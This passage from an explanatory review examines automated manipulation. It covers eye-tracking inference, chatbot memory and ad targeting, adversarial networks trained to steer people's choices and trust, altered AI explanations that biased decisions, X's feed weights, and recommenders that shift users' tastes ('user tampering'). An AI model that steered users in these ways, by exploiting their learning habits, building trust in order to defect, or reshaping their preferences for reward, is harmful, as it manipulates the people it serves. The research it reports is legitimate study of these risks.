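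### Eye tracking and other sensors

The essay *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation* argues that eye movements are probably the most valuable data of all. It suggests that, with billions of hours of recordings, tiny differences in scrolling speed or facial expression could reveal how people think. It offers no measurements to support this.

The argument relies on sample size, but a large sample helps less with predictions about individuals than it might seem to. Suppose people pause 50 milliseconds longer on posts that upset them, but their pauses vary with a standard deviation of 500 milliseconds. A billion pauses would establish the average difference beyond doubt, but a single pause would reveal almost nothing, since an upsetting post would hold someone longer than a neutral one only about 53% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in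 one person, by the usual statistical standard, the app would need roughly 1,600 pauses on posts of each kind. A heavy user might supply those in a few weeks, so the idea isn't absurd, but the app would get a slowly improving estimate of her general reactions, not a reading of her thoughts.

Systems have had modest measured success at inferring personality. Hoppe and colleagues (2018) fitted 42 people with eye trackers while they ran an errand on a university campus, and used the recordings to classify them as low, medium or high scorers on each of the five main personality traits. For four of the traits, the classifications were correct between 40% and 49% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Sensor data is much more effective for recognising people. Nair and colleagues (2023) could identify one virtual reality player from more than 50,000 with 94% accuracy, using 100 seconds of head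 and hand movements. That would let a company connect a player to an existing profile, but identifying the player doesn't reveal what would persuade them.

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) points out that an AI assistant in glasses with cameras and microphones could see and hear whatever the wearer sees and hears. He also imagines virtual waiters who read each customer's face and adjust their sales pitch, though he has no measurements for this. Even without reading faces, the assistant could learn which shops the wearer visits, whom they meet and what they talk about.

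### What chatbot memory adds

A chatbot without memory can use only what a user says in the current conversation. Memory lets it save notes for later conversations, so a remark made in March about a divorce can affect an answer in August about holidays. The notes work as a profile in plain language. Users can read and delete them, which they usually can't do with a profile stored as an embedding.

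*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 regular ChatGPT users who donated their data. Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember something in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without an explicit request, although the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and could have missed requests phrased differently.

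About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked it to, yet it had stored health information about 35% of participants. These percentages are approximate because another model, GPT-4o, labelled the memories. In a check on 100 of them, it agreed with human judges about personal data 74% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 88% of the time.

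Most memories (84%) were accurate in the sense that they came directly from what the user had said. That makes memory a better source than guesses based on writing style, but memories can become outdated. For example, someone who was afraid of changing jobs last year may have changed jobs since.

### How companies use chats

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By late October it had made them available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements appear on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan.

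According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, if a user has turned personalisation off, the system chooses ads based on the current conversation and basic context such as general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Users can turn off the use of past chats and memory separately. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

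*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, rather than just matching keywords. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) describes buying two ads to see what an advertiser can do. Advertisers can describe the conversations they want to appear beside, and they can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. They need at least 25,000 matches to target the people on a list, but they can use shorter lists to exclude people.

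OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that they don't appear near conversations about health or politics, and that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. Advertisers may still learn about users indirectly, because a firm that aims an ad at conversations about debt can guess what the people who click were discussing.

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI features to personalise posts, videos and ads on its platforms in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The company promises not to use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects to show people ads, but it makes no such promise about posts and videos.

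According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), however, Anthropic has said its chatbot, Claude, will remain free of ads.

Data can also leave a chatbot through tracking code on its website. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that fifteen chatbots sent chat identifiers or the web addresses of conversations to outside advertising, analytics or social media services. Several also exposed users' names or email addresses. An identifier can help an outside firm link someone's visit to a chatbot with their activity elsewhere, even though it doesn't contain the text of the chat. Company statements about advertising therefore don't cover everything that happens to chat data.

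### Traits, responses and susceptibility

Most of the studies above predict traits, but someone who wants to steer a user needs to know what the user will do, or which tactic will change that behavior.

| Prediction | Question | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | What is this person like? | She is more extraverted than average | Compare with a questionnaire |
| Response | What will she do if she sees this? | She has a 32% chance of accepting the invitation | Record what similar users do |
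| Susceptibility | How much does this tactic change what she does? | A countdown raises her chance from 20% to 35% | Show the countdown to a random half of similar users |

The person most likely to buy something may not be the person a sales tactic influences most. Suppose Ana has a 60% chance of buying a course if its page shows a countdown and a 58% chance if it doesn't, while Ben has a 35% chance with the countdown and a 20% chance without it. A system that predicts purchases will choose Ana, who would probably have bought the course anyway, while a system that looks for people swayed by the countdown will choose Ben. The second system can't find Ben from ordinary sales records alone, because nobody sees the same page both with and without the countdown at the same moment. It needs an experiment, which a platform can run on its own users at little cost.

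Predicting traits accurately helps little with either task. Suppose predicted extraversion has a correlation of 0.40 with real extraversion, and real extraversion has a correlation of 0.20 with responding to some tactic. If the traces have no other connection to the response, the prediction has a correlation of only 0.08 with it. Experiments on persuasion are needed to test whether messages tailored to a trait persuade better.

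Knowing a user's traits can help a system choose a tactic when someone has already measured how those traits relate to the tactic's effect. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people with less education were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. In a study of 212 Indian users, Zaman and Garimella found that ChatGPT histories revealed education better than search histories did. A company could combine these findings to target users by education, but it would do better to test the dark pattern on its own users and have a model find which traces in their data go with a larger effect, which wouldn't require knowing anyone's education.

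Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Online Influence Campaigns*, write that analysing people's digital footprints now makes it relatively easy to find those who are more susceptible to manipulation. That may be true of some tactics, but many studies of vulnerability measure something other than susceptibility to manipulation. For example, *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* found that Facebook activity moderately predicted a tendency towards problematic use of social networks. People with this tendency might be easier to keep online with badges and notifications, or they might already use the app so much that another badge would make no difference.

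Advertising systems mostly predict how users will respond. OpenAI selects ads partly by their expected outcomes, and the video app estimates whether the woman will accept its next request. Both can do this without inferring what kind of person the user is.

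## Can an algorithm learn to steer a person's choices?

A system that chooses a single item only needs to predict the person's next response, but one that steers someone over many steps must also predict how each response will change later ones. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built software that learned to do this from records of ordinary play in a simple game. The software steered 157 new people toward one of two squares, which they chose 70% of the time even though both squares held the same number of rewards.

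This is the same game in which an algorithm exploited people's liking for patterns. Participants choose between two squares 100 times and earn one cent for each reward they find. Before each pick, the software decides whether each square holds a reward, and participants never learn what the other square would have paid. The software must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the course of the game, so it can't put them all on the square it wants people to choose and controls only when they appear.

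### How timing alone creates a preference

Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards, shows why timing matters. In this model, a person keeps an estimate, *Q*, of what each square is worth. After each pick, she updates the estimate for the square she picked:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is 1 if she found a reward and 0 if she didn't, and α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. A softmax rule then turns the two estimates into the probability that she picks square A next:

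P(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(*Q*<sub>A</sub> − *Q*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the square with the higher estimate.

Suppose α = 0.5, β = 3 and both estimates start at zero, so she is equally likely to pick A or B first. If she picks A and finds a reward, *Q*<sub>A</sub> rises to 0.5 and her chance of picking A again rises to about 82%. If the software now places a reward on B, she has only an 18% chance of seeing it, compared with 50% before her first pick. The reward uses up one of B's 25 in either case.

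She becomes less likely to pick A if it stops giving rewards. The probability falls to 68% after one unrewarded pick and to 59% after two, whereas a second reward would have raised it to 90%. The software therefore does best to reward A from time to time and use up B's rewards while she prefers A.

The timing of rewards can shift a person's choices within four picks. Suppose she chooses between squares A and B, and each holds one reward. If both rewards are set for the first pick, the squares are interchangeable, and on average she picks A half the time. If B's reward is moved to the fourth pick, her chances of picking A on each of the four picks, averaged over all possible outcomes, are 50%, 66%, 60% and 57%, or 58% overall. If the squares swapped schedules, she would pick A 42% of the time.

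Real people may not learn this way, and a schedule that suits one kind of learner can fail with another. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, simulated a Q-learner playing the full game. When all of A's rewards came first and all of B's came last, the simulated player picked A 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and one that adapted to each pick raised it to 70%. But with a fixed schedule optimised for a different model of learning, the player picked A only 53% of the time. About 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> fixed schedules satisfy the 25-reward limit, too many to test on people, so a designer needs a model of the player to search them, and the quality of the result depends on how accurate that model is.

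### Training on an imitation of people

Dezfouli and colleagues began by training a neural network to imitate people, rather than assuming that people follow Q-learning or any other particular rule. They used the choices of 484 participants who had played the game under ordinary conditions. The network reads a person's picks and rewards in order and keeps a running summary of them, called its internal state. From this it calculates the probability of each possible next pick, and training adjusts the network to make the picks people actually made more probable. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had earlier used the same method to study decision-making in people with depression (*Models that learn how humans learn*, 2019). The best network for the two-square game had only ten internal units, according to Dezfouli and colleagues' supplement.

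The researchers then froze the imitator and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, which they call the adversary. Before each pick, the adversary received the imitator's internal state, the trial number and the number of rewards it had already placed. It could put a reward on one square, both or neither. During training, it earned a point each time the imitator picked the target square. Since each placement affected later picks, the adversary could learn to give up a point now to gain several later. The team tried versions with up to 900,000 training steps, which would have been impractical with human players.

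Finally, the researchers recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These people now made the choices instead of the imitator, which followed each person's picks and updated its internal state. The adversary used that state to decide where to place the next rewards. Neither network had earlier data on these people, but the two could adapt to each person's behaviour within 100 picks.

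The adversary got the imitator to pick the target 76.4% of the time, but it did less well against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those whose choices trained the imitator. The adversary may also have learned to exploit errors in the imitation, which would not help it with real players.

In simulated games, the adversary learned to open with a run of rewards on the target, then space them out once the imitator had settled there. It put rewards on the other square when the imitator was unlikely to choose it. When the imitator strayed, the adversary briefly put more rewards on the target. One simulated player tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary put rewards on the other square right after these visits, when the player was about to return to the target.

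Nobody programmed these tactics, and they were specific to the kind of learner the adversary trained against. An adversary trained against simulated Q-learners got them to pick the target 73.4% of the time, but its rate fell to 58.1% against a network that imitated people. The adversary trained against that network reached 55.2% against Q-learners. This is good evidence that the adversary trained on the imitation exploited particular habits of human choice, and that its success depended on how well the imitation had captured them.

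A participant who prefers the target in this game is drawing a sensible conclusion from a misleading sample. The target has paid more often in her experience because the adversary chose which rewards she would probably see. This fits Renzo's idea that a manipulator turns a person's reasoning against itself, although the harm here amounts to a few cents.

### Causing mistakes and winning trust

Dezfouli and colleagues tried the method on two other tasks. In the first, participants watched a series of 350 shapes and had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, but not when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and was rewarded during training for causing mistakes. It received no information about how each participant was responding. The researchers trained the imitator on data from 770 people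 and tested the adversary on another 139.

Participants made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary set the order and 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, without bunching them so tightly that people became alert again. The effect is small, about two extra errors in 350 trials, but it shows that an order learned in advance and not adapted to the individual can make people perform worse.

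The second task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could send any portion to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much of the tripled sum to return. For example, if the participant sent 10 units, the trustee received 30 and could return 10, leaving both players with 20. The adversary played the trustee. Its imitator had learned from 232 people who played against a trustee that returned random shares.

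The researchers trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings and tested it on 209 people. It returned large shares in the early rounds, which encouraged participants to invest more. Then it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. Confidence tricksters use the same pattern, but this system learned it from records of how people invest after generous and stingy repayments.

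The second adversary's training reward was instead highest when both players ended the game with equal earnings. It also made generous early repayments to build trust, but it kept later repayments in proportion to what the participant had invested. Among the 155 people who played against it, the gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with either the random or the selfish trustee. Both adversaries used the same model of human behavior and the same training method, so the reward the researchers chose determined whether an adversary exploited people or cooperated with them.

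### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein had devised the two-square game for a competition. They wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice, which predict the probability of each pick, could steer people better than general psychological principles. Entrants to the static track submitted a schedule of rewards that was fixed in advance and the same for every participant. Entrants to the dynamic track submitted a program that could react to each pick. The organisers assigned more of the 3,521 participants to the best-performing entries to compare the leaders more precisely.

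The competition produced two papers in 2025 with different lessons. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, by the organisers' team, concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the game. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition*, the most effective schedule came from CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), a model that combines several tendencies, such as repeating the last choice out of inertia or trying the other option to see what happens. Its schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or intuition.

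Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, who designed the pattern-based algorithm, argue nearly the opposite, that models based solely on reward learning may be incomplete because they leave out the attraction of patterns. They based their algorithm, RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick"), on a psychological hunch, not a quantitative model of choice. Its 69.8% was the highest figure in either track.

According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, colleagues who tested early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the team decided to include a logic that players could work out. In the first 11 trials, the algorithm rewarded every second pick of the target. It then widened the gap in stages until it rewarded only every fifth pick, and narrowed it again towards the end. If a participant picked ten times in a row without a reward, the algorithm returned to an easier pattern.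 Any rewards for the other square that it had not yet hidden came in the final trials.

People playing against RaCaS tried to earn as much as they could, but on average they did no better than if they had chosen by tossing a coin, which would find an average of 25 of the 50 rewards. They rarely tried the other square and usually found nothing when they did, so they had little chance to discover that it held just as many rewards.

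Both teams can call their method the best because CATIE's schedule appears to have won the static track, while RaCaS won the dynamic track and also beat every static entry. The intervals Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report for their lead imply a figure of roughly 65% for the best static schedule.

| Schedule | What it is based on | Reacts to each pick? | Picks of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | A network trained on an imitation of people | Yes | 70% |
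| RaCaS | People's attraction to patterns | Yes | 69.8% |
| CATIE schedule | A quantitative model of choice | No | Roughly 65% |
| RaCaS team's best static schedule | Psychological intuition | No | About 64% |

RaCaS could see each participant's picks and CATIE's static schedule could not, so comparing them does not settle whether intuition beats modelling. The static track offers a fairer comparison, since the RaCaS team also entered a schedule there based on intuition. It put the target's rewards early and hid many of the others just after a target reward, when people rarely switch. The gap was small, and *Behind RaCaS* reports that the schedule's result was not significantly different from the winner's.

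A fair test in the dynamic track would compare RaCaS with a program that used CATIE to react to each pick. The closest available comparison is with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which reached almost the same figure in the same game, though with different participants. The contrast between models and psychology is also less sharp than the two papers suggest, since CATIE is itself a mathematical description of psychological tendencies.

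For automation, the important difference is what each method requires. The RaCaS team needed an insight about people, several rounds of testing on colleagues and rules written for this one game. The adversary needed 484 records of people playing, and the same procedure worked on two other tasks. A company that already has records of its users' choices could try the second approach.

### Can a system tell who is easy to steer?

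The average was 70%, but some participants in the competition picked the target almost every time and others hardly favoured it. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues proposed a way to predict these differences before any steering begins.

They replaced the imitator with an even smaller network, with four internal units, and studied where its predictions settle if the same event keeps happening. A state where they settle is called a fixed point, and a fixed point that nearby states move towards is called an attractor. The Q-learner above also has an attractor. If A never gives a reward, *Q*<sub>A</sub> shrinks towards zero and her chance of picking A settles at 50%, as long as B's estimate is also zero.

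In the two-square game, the fixed point for picks without a reward moved from log-odds of −0.24 (a probability of about 44%) under ordinary conditions to +1.11 (about 75%) under the adversary. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's decisions, not just single picks. A simpler reading is that people learned to expect gaps between rewards on the target, so a pick that earned nothing no longer discouraged them. Either way, they would keep returning to a square that had stopped giving rewards.

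A large change in a fixed point can accompany a small change in behaviour. In the task with common and rare shapes, George and colleagues found that the fixed point for the rare shape moved from −2.81 to +1.32, which corresponds to a change in probability from about 6% to 79%. Yet Dezfouli and colleagues' participants made only about two extra errors in that task. The fixed point describes what the network would do if the same event repeated forever, and a participant who sees a rare shape once in ten trials never gets close to that condition.

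A person's fixed point at baseline correlated at −0.60 with their susceptibility, meaning how strongly the adversary affected them. By the formula used earlier for personality, a correlation of that size would correctly place a person above or below average susceptibility about 70% of the time. About 36% of people were resistant, and they had been close to indifferent at baseline.

The correlation between baseline and susceptibility could help someone choose whom to target, but it may be partly an artefact. The reported slope of −0.86 logits per logit suggests that susceptibility means the change from baseline. If two measurements, *X* and *Y*, are unrelated and vary equally, *X* has a correlation of −1/√2, or about −0.71, with the change *Y* − *X*, and the slope is −1. This happens because a person who starts unusually high has more room to come down. The reported correlation and slope are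 both close to what this effect would produce by itself. If susceptibility does mean the change from baseline, two people who started one logit apart would end up only 0.14 apart, so the baseline would be of little use in predicting where the adversary takes someone. A better test would measure people first, steer them later and check whether the baseline predicts their final behaviour.

George and colleagues also propose an audit. An auditor would fit the small network to each user's activity log, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices and compare it with the range found among people whom nobody had tried to steer. A fixed point that drifted outside that range would count as evidence of hidden steering. The auditor would need the logs and an unsteered reference group, which may be hard to find on a large platform. People's habits also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new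 job or boredom, so the audit would need a low rate of false alarms before anyone could treat its results as evidence.

### How far do these results reach?

Participants in the two-square game would have earned only 50 cents for finding all 50 rewards, and they had no reason to prefer either square before the game began. Someone choosing a doctor or a political party has more to lose from a bad choice, and usually has opinions that a schedule of rewards would have to overcome.

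The software also controlled every reward in the game. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether a learned model of people can be used to steer them without such control. Participants had an AI recommendation to help them judge, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. An explanation showed how much each fact had contributed to the recommendation. The researchers trained a small network on the decisions of 272 people to predict how others would respond to a recommendation and its explanation. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

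Li and Yin then used the network to find explanations that would push people towards biased decisions, such as judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. The AI's recommendations stayed the same, and each altered explanation still had to support the recommendation it came with. In three of the four tasks, people who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw ordinary ones, on at least one of two fairness measures. They rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong, though similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that. When they used the same method to help people judge when to trust the AI, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

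This extends the evidence from rewards to information, and from coloured squares to decisions that somewhat resemble real ones. But each participant judged only 15 separate cases, and the system did not adapt to their responses, so the experiment provides no evidence about gradual steering.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used networks that imitate people to train an algorithm to manage a shared fund. In each round, the algorithm divided money among four players, who decided how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%. The algorithm was rewarded for the total that all the players kept over the whole game, so it benefited when they returned enough to sustain the fund. It learned to withhold money from players who returned nothing, usually for a few rounds, and then to make them a generous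 offer to encourage them to contribute again.

In the first experiment, groups with this manager kept about 150% more than groups under the best of three simple rules. In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row, and the amount they kept grew from the first game to the third, so familiarity strengthened the influence. But the manager was working for the players, and in that experiment they knew its aim. The selfish trustee would probably do worse in a second game, because people would remember that it returned nothing at the end of the first.

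Nobody has shown that a preference created in the two-square game lasts beyond its 100 picks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard their 69.8% as a lower bound on what RaCaS could do, because they chose many of its parameters arbitrarily. That is reasonable for this game, but the bound does not apply outside it. A platform has advantages the experimenters lacked, including months of contact and no rule that every option must hold equal rewards. But it also has to compete with friends, other apps and everything else that affects what a person wants.

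Imitating people is also harder outside a simple game. An adversary searches for unusual sequences of events that produce its target behaviour, and the imitator's training data may not show how people respond to anything similar. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. Their game has only two squares and two outcomes, so data from 484 players can cover much of what might happen. A social media user chooses among thousands of items, and a model trained on past behaviour can be badly wrong about how she would respond to a new sequence.

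## What makes stepwise influence automatable on social platforms?

Dezfouli and colleagues had to recruit and pay players and build a game in which software controlled every reward before they could steer anyone. A social platform already has most of what they had to set up, because an ordinary feed needs the same things.

| Platform feature | Part of the loop it supplies | What a laboratory does instead |
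|---|---|---|
| Control of the next item | Choosing what to show | Writes a game or a set of screens |
| Immediate measurement | Recording the response | Logs choices or hands out questionnaires |
| Repeated contact | Running the loop again | Pays people to come back |
| Notifications | Restarting the loop after a user leaves | Emails participants and hopes they reply |
| Many comparable users | Predicting one person's response from other people's | Recruits a few hundred people |
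| Cheap experiments | Finding out which choice works better | Designs and funds a new study |

A feed can influence people only while they are looking at it. With notifications, a video app can also reach a user at eight in the evening, when she usually watches, and record whether she opens the notification. The app can then test different times too.

Outside researchers have to create comparable users from scratch. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X, each operated by a language model playing a fixed character. Each character had 80 accounts, so the team could vary the age, gender or location given to X while keeping the behaviour the same. They still could not rewind an account to see what X would have shown it after a different click, whereas a platform can rerun its own software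 on altered data at any time.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed. It released a new version in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights on 13 August. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted account of the August code, follows a request through the system.

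When a user opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from the rest of the platform, where a model looks for posts that suit the user's history. A larger model then predicts about sixty responses to each candidate, including the chance that this user will like it, reply, copy the link, mute the author or report the post, and the number of seconds they will spend looking at it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results:

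score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + …

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> might be the predicted chance of a like and *w*<sub>1</sub> the weight for likes. The software then makes a few adjustments. For instance, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The software selects 50 posts, removes any that fail its visibility checks and shows 35.

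In August a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report had a weight of −234. JOPR explains that these weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the score falls by 0.0234, which a 5% chance of a like would more than offset.

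The code shows what X rewards but not what the model predicts for a particular person, because the prediction also depends on that person's history. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the January release also left out the training data and the final version of the model.

### What one weight can do

Suppose a user follows three accounts that have each posted something new, and only one of them, a friend, follows her back. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's from August: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. X also adds 15 to the reply weight when the author and the viewer follow each other.

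| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guide to tiling | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A politician she can't stand | 2% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Her friend's new kitchen | 30% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.77 |

If her screen has room for two posts, adding the bonus changes what she sees from the tiling guide and the politician to the kitchen and the tiling guide. The available posts, her profile and the predictions stay the same.

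X introduced this bonus to solve a similar problem. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says angry replies were causing people to see more of the posts that had angered them. Bier says the change cut such "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, though the article includes no data to support this. He also describes the bonus as a 15-fold boost, but the code that JOPR examined raises the weight only fourfold, from 5 to 20.

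The formula has changed considerably since Twitter first published its weights in 2023. At that time, a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, according to a reading quoted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The 2023 formula apparently did not predict how long people would look at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* presents this as a good thing, because people stare at trashy content that they would never share. The August 2026 code counts viewing time at 0.004 per predicted second, so 30 predicted seconds add as much as a 24% chance of a like.

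Smaller changes come every few weeks. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists five successive weights for the "not interested" button between August and December 2026, over which the weight moved from −43.2 to −55.72. Meanwhile, the weight for a like rose to 0.708.

### Learning from experiments on users

Staff can choose between two sets of weights with an A/B test. The platform assigns users at random to version A or version B and compares how the two groups behave. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in behavior beyond chance comes from the difference between versions.

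Large numbers of users make these tests very sensitive. Suppose 40% of users come back the next day. With a million people in each group, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.07 percentage points, so an improvement of 0.2 points stands out. With 100 people in each group, chance produces gaps of about 7 points, which would hide the improvement. *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation* suggests that research inside technology companies could outpace university psychology for reasons like this. The arithmetic supports this claim, at least on precision.

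In a plain A/B test, half the users keep getting the worse version until the test ends. A multi-armed bandit algorithm gives fewer users the worse version by shifting them towards whatever is doing well while it continues to try the alternatives. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, or one-armed bandits, whose odds are unknown.

Suppose an old post has earned 150 likes from 1,000 views, and a new one has earned 2 likes from 10. The old post's true like rate is almost certainly close to 15%, while the new post's could be 5% or 40%. One common method randomly draws a plausible rate for each post, based on its results so far, and shows the post with the higher draw. If the method starts by treating every rate as equally likely, the new post has the higher draw about 78% of the time. The new post therefore gets more views, and the method soon stops choosing it if its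 rate turns out to be poor. X's code contains an option of this kind for posts that few people have seen, although JOPR found it switched off by default. A contextual bandit also uses the user's profile, so it can learn that one post suits people who watch repair clips and another suits other users.

### One click or a hundred

Bandits and X's published score are both based on the user's response to the item on the screen. X's score includes the chance that the user will follow the author, which affects later feeds, but it has no general term for a post's effect on the user over the next few months. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can score a whole sequence of recommendations. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to use it.

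The length of that sequence affects whether a system gets more clicks by changing a user's tastes. Suppose the video app can show the woman repair clips, which she opens 30% of the time, or clips of neighbours quarrelling, which she opens 10% of the time until she has seen ten of them and 50% of the time after that. A system that maximizes only the next click always shows repair clips and gets an average of 30 clicks from 100 clips. A system that maximizes clicks over all 100 starts with ten quarrels, which get about one click, and then shows 90 more, which get about 45. Changing her taste produces more clicks on average if the system counts more than 20 clips.

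Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to just under 1. The system maximises

*r<sub>t</sub>* + γ*r<sub>t+1</sub>* + γ<sup>2</sup>*r<sub>t+2</sub>* + …

With γ = 0, only the next response counts. With γ = 0.9, a click 50 clips from now counts about 0.5% as much as a click now, and the repair clips still score higher than the quarrels. With γ = 0.99, it counts about 61% as much, and the quarrels score higher. An engineer who raises γ to improve long-term satisfaction could unintentionally reward the system for changing what the woman likes.

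A system with γ = 0 can still change her, but only as a side effect. For example, it might show her a few quarrels because similar users watch them, and her taste for quarrels might grow.

### How selection can bring the incentive back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a recommender built to optimize only for the next click can still end up steering its users when a second process selects among such systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better, by making them more predictable, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions.

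The researchers used population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies the new copies' settings. Suppose every copy of the video app's recommender is trained only on the next click, and one happens to show more quarrels. Later, its users click more than the other copies' users, so the procedure duplicates it. The selection has then rewarded a long-term effect on users, even though none of the copies planned it.

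Krueger and colleagues used a simple game to test whether learners meant to consider only the current round would give up reward now for more later. In each round, a learner either defects or cooperates. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that considers only the current round should defect, and under ordinary training it nearly always did. Under population-based training with many copies, learners often cooperated, although the reward was unchanged. Some learners also cooperated without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, a simple algorithm with γ = 0, which gives future rewards no weight, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it was often cooperating again when the point from its previous cooperation arrived, and it attributed that point to the new action.

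They then simulated a news recommender. Each article at the top of the page made simulated users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so a weak system may pass a safety test that a stronger one would fail.

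These are toy simulations, and the researchers built the drift in users' interests into the last one. The simulations show that selection can exploit such a drift, but they don't show that real readers drift this way. Still, the mechanism needs only systems that affect their users differently and a rule that keeps those that perform best. A company applies such a rule if it tries two short-sighted models on separate groups for three months and keeps the one with more return visits. Its selection would be much weaker than in the simple game, where failures were most common when populations were large and replacement was frequent.

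A possible remedy is to rotate the copies among groups of users, so that when one copy changes its users' tastes, the next copy benefits. Krueger and colleagues found that this worked well in their simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### A simulated feed that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied systems that plan ahead. They call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates a person's opinions to raise its long-term reward. They begin with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she likes politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both students, but the students will respond differently to an article about national politics. Every recommender's results depend on hidden interests like these. If its choices can also change those interests, and the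 change brings more clicks later, it can increase its reward by tampering.

A system can have this opportunity without using it. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it would make a different recommendation had it been trained in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. The definition is precise, but nobody can train a system in that world except in a simulation.

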